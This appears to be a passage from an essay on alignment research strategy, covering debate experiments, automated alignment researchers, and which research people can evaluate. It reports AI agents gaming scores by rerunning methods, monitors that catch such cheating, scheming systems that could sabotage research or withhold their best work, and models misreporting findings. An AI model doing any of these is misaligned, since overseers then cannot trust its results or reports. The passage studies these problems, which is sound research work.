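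*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser did not improve it. But each question had only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. Weaker AI judges mostly did not improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

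Stronger models may make oversight harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight methods, in which debate did best but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Ren's rule could easily have given the wrong advice here, because Ren and colleagues classified QuALITY, a reading test whose scores closely follow general ability, under scalable oversight. Scaling was going to solve the reading task, but supervising stronger models is a separate problem.

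### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, the supply of research labor can grow with compute too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether they can in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows program. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

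For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and writes a short paper proposing a training method.
2. A monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains a small open model, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
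4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualifies the method if general ability has clearly fallen.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. For example, raising a model from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 50% of one gap and 8% of another gives $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.08} = 0.2$, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

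For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In the experiment described earlier, where Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early Opus 4.8, its best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea. Doing so took 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

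The comparison is unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while people submitted an idea and never saw its results. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed an approach people published in 2023, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Removing the literature survey lowered the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this compares single runs. People had also built the benchmarks. This seems like good evidence that early targeted work can be worth doing even if machines later take over the field, because it gives those machines methods to build on and a way to test them.

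As a side effect, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on general ability missed these drops because it could detect only larger ones. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

The study suggests that failures with good benchmarks may soon be easy to reduce, which makes them a weaker choice for human researchers. People could add more by finding new failures and building ways to measure them, because agents need an existing score to improve. Chen and colleagues also worry about failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing each fix would then take days rather than half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

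### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can tell whether it is any good:

- **"Number go up" research** aims to improve a clear measurement. The work on the ten failures is almost entirely of this kind.
- **Normal science** relies on experiments, predictions and mathematics. Judging it takes more skill than reading a score, but people have a fairly good record of doing so. Much interpretability work belongs here.
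- **Conceptual research** offers no experiment or proof to settle the matter, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include identifying new threats and planning an overall strategy for safety.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the first two. When developers know how to evaluate a kind of work, they can train a system to do it, or at least notice when it goes wrong. In conceptual research, though, a system could learn to write whatever its judges find persuasive. People already disagree about which human work on alignment is good, and philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record of reaching agreement than physicists do.

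Carlsmith's plan is therefore to automate the experimental research first, and use large amounts of it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. In both cases the experimenters know the right answer and the judges don't, as in the debate experiments.

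The plan becomes much harder if the AI systems are scheming, because they could sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Mistakes can also be more serious than in other fields. If a bug in capabilities research ruins a training run, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance if they make a mistake in arguing that a powerful system is safe.

Machines may take longer to do conceptual work reliably, because good conceptual work is hard to recognize. This makes it look attractive to someone choosing a project. But human conceptual work is hard to judge too, so a researcher who moves into it may avoid being overtaken and still have no good way to tell whether the work is right.

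### Present problems that resemble future ones

Another proposal is to study problems in today's models that seem to arise in the same way as the problems people fear in future ones. Researchers often create bad behavior on purpose to study it, but here they would look for problems that occur naturally.

Adversarial examples are one candidate. They exploit the difference between what developers wanted a network to learn and what it learned. A powerful AI system that searched for the best outcome according to its learned values could exploit the same kind of difference. This is close to Soares's worry about extreme outcomes. On this view, putting an extra filter in front of a chatbot may stop misuse, but researchers would learn little from it about that difference. They would learn much more from training an image classifier to make only the mistakes that people make, even if the method were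 too expensive for any product.

The other main candidate is whether a model's answers reflect what it has worked out internally. Researchers would eventually like a system that knows more than they do to tell them what it knows, not what they expect to hear. Training a model to be consistent is not enough, because it could give the same wrong answer every time. Zyskind's result looks like a small natural case of the problem, since the models could correctly identify a question as open and still describe it as partly studied. Researchers can study this case now because they can check the answers.

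Under this proposal, a team that learns why models misreport research may have learned something useful even if scaling fixes the problem in the next model. The main weakness is that it is hard to tell which problems share a cause, since two failures can look alike and have little in common. Failure on the present version of a problem is also hard to interpret. It might be a warning about future systems, but neural networks also failed at pronoun resolution and SCAN for years before later systems solved them.
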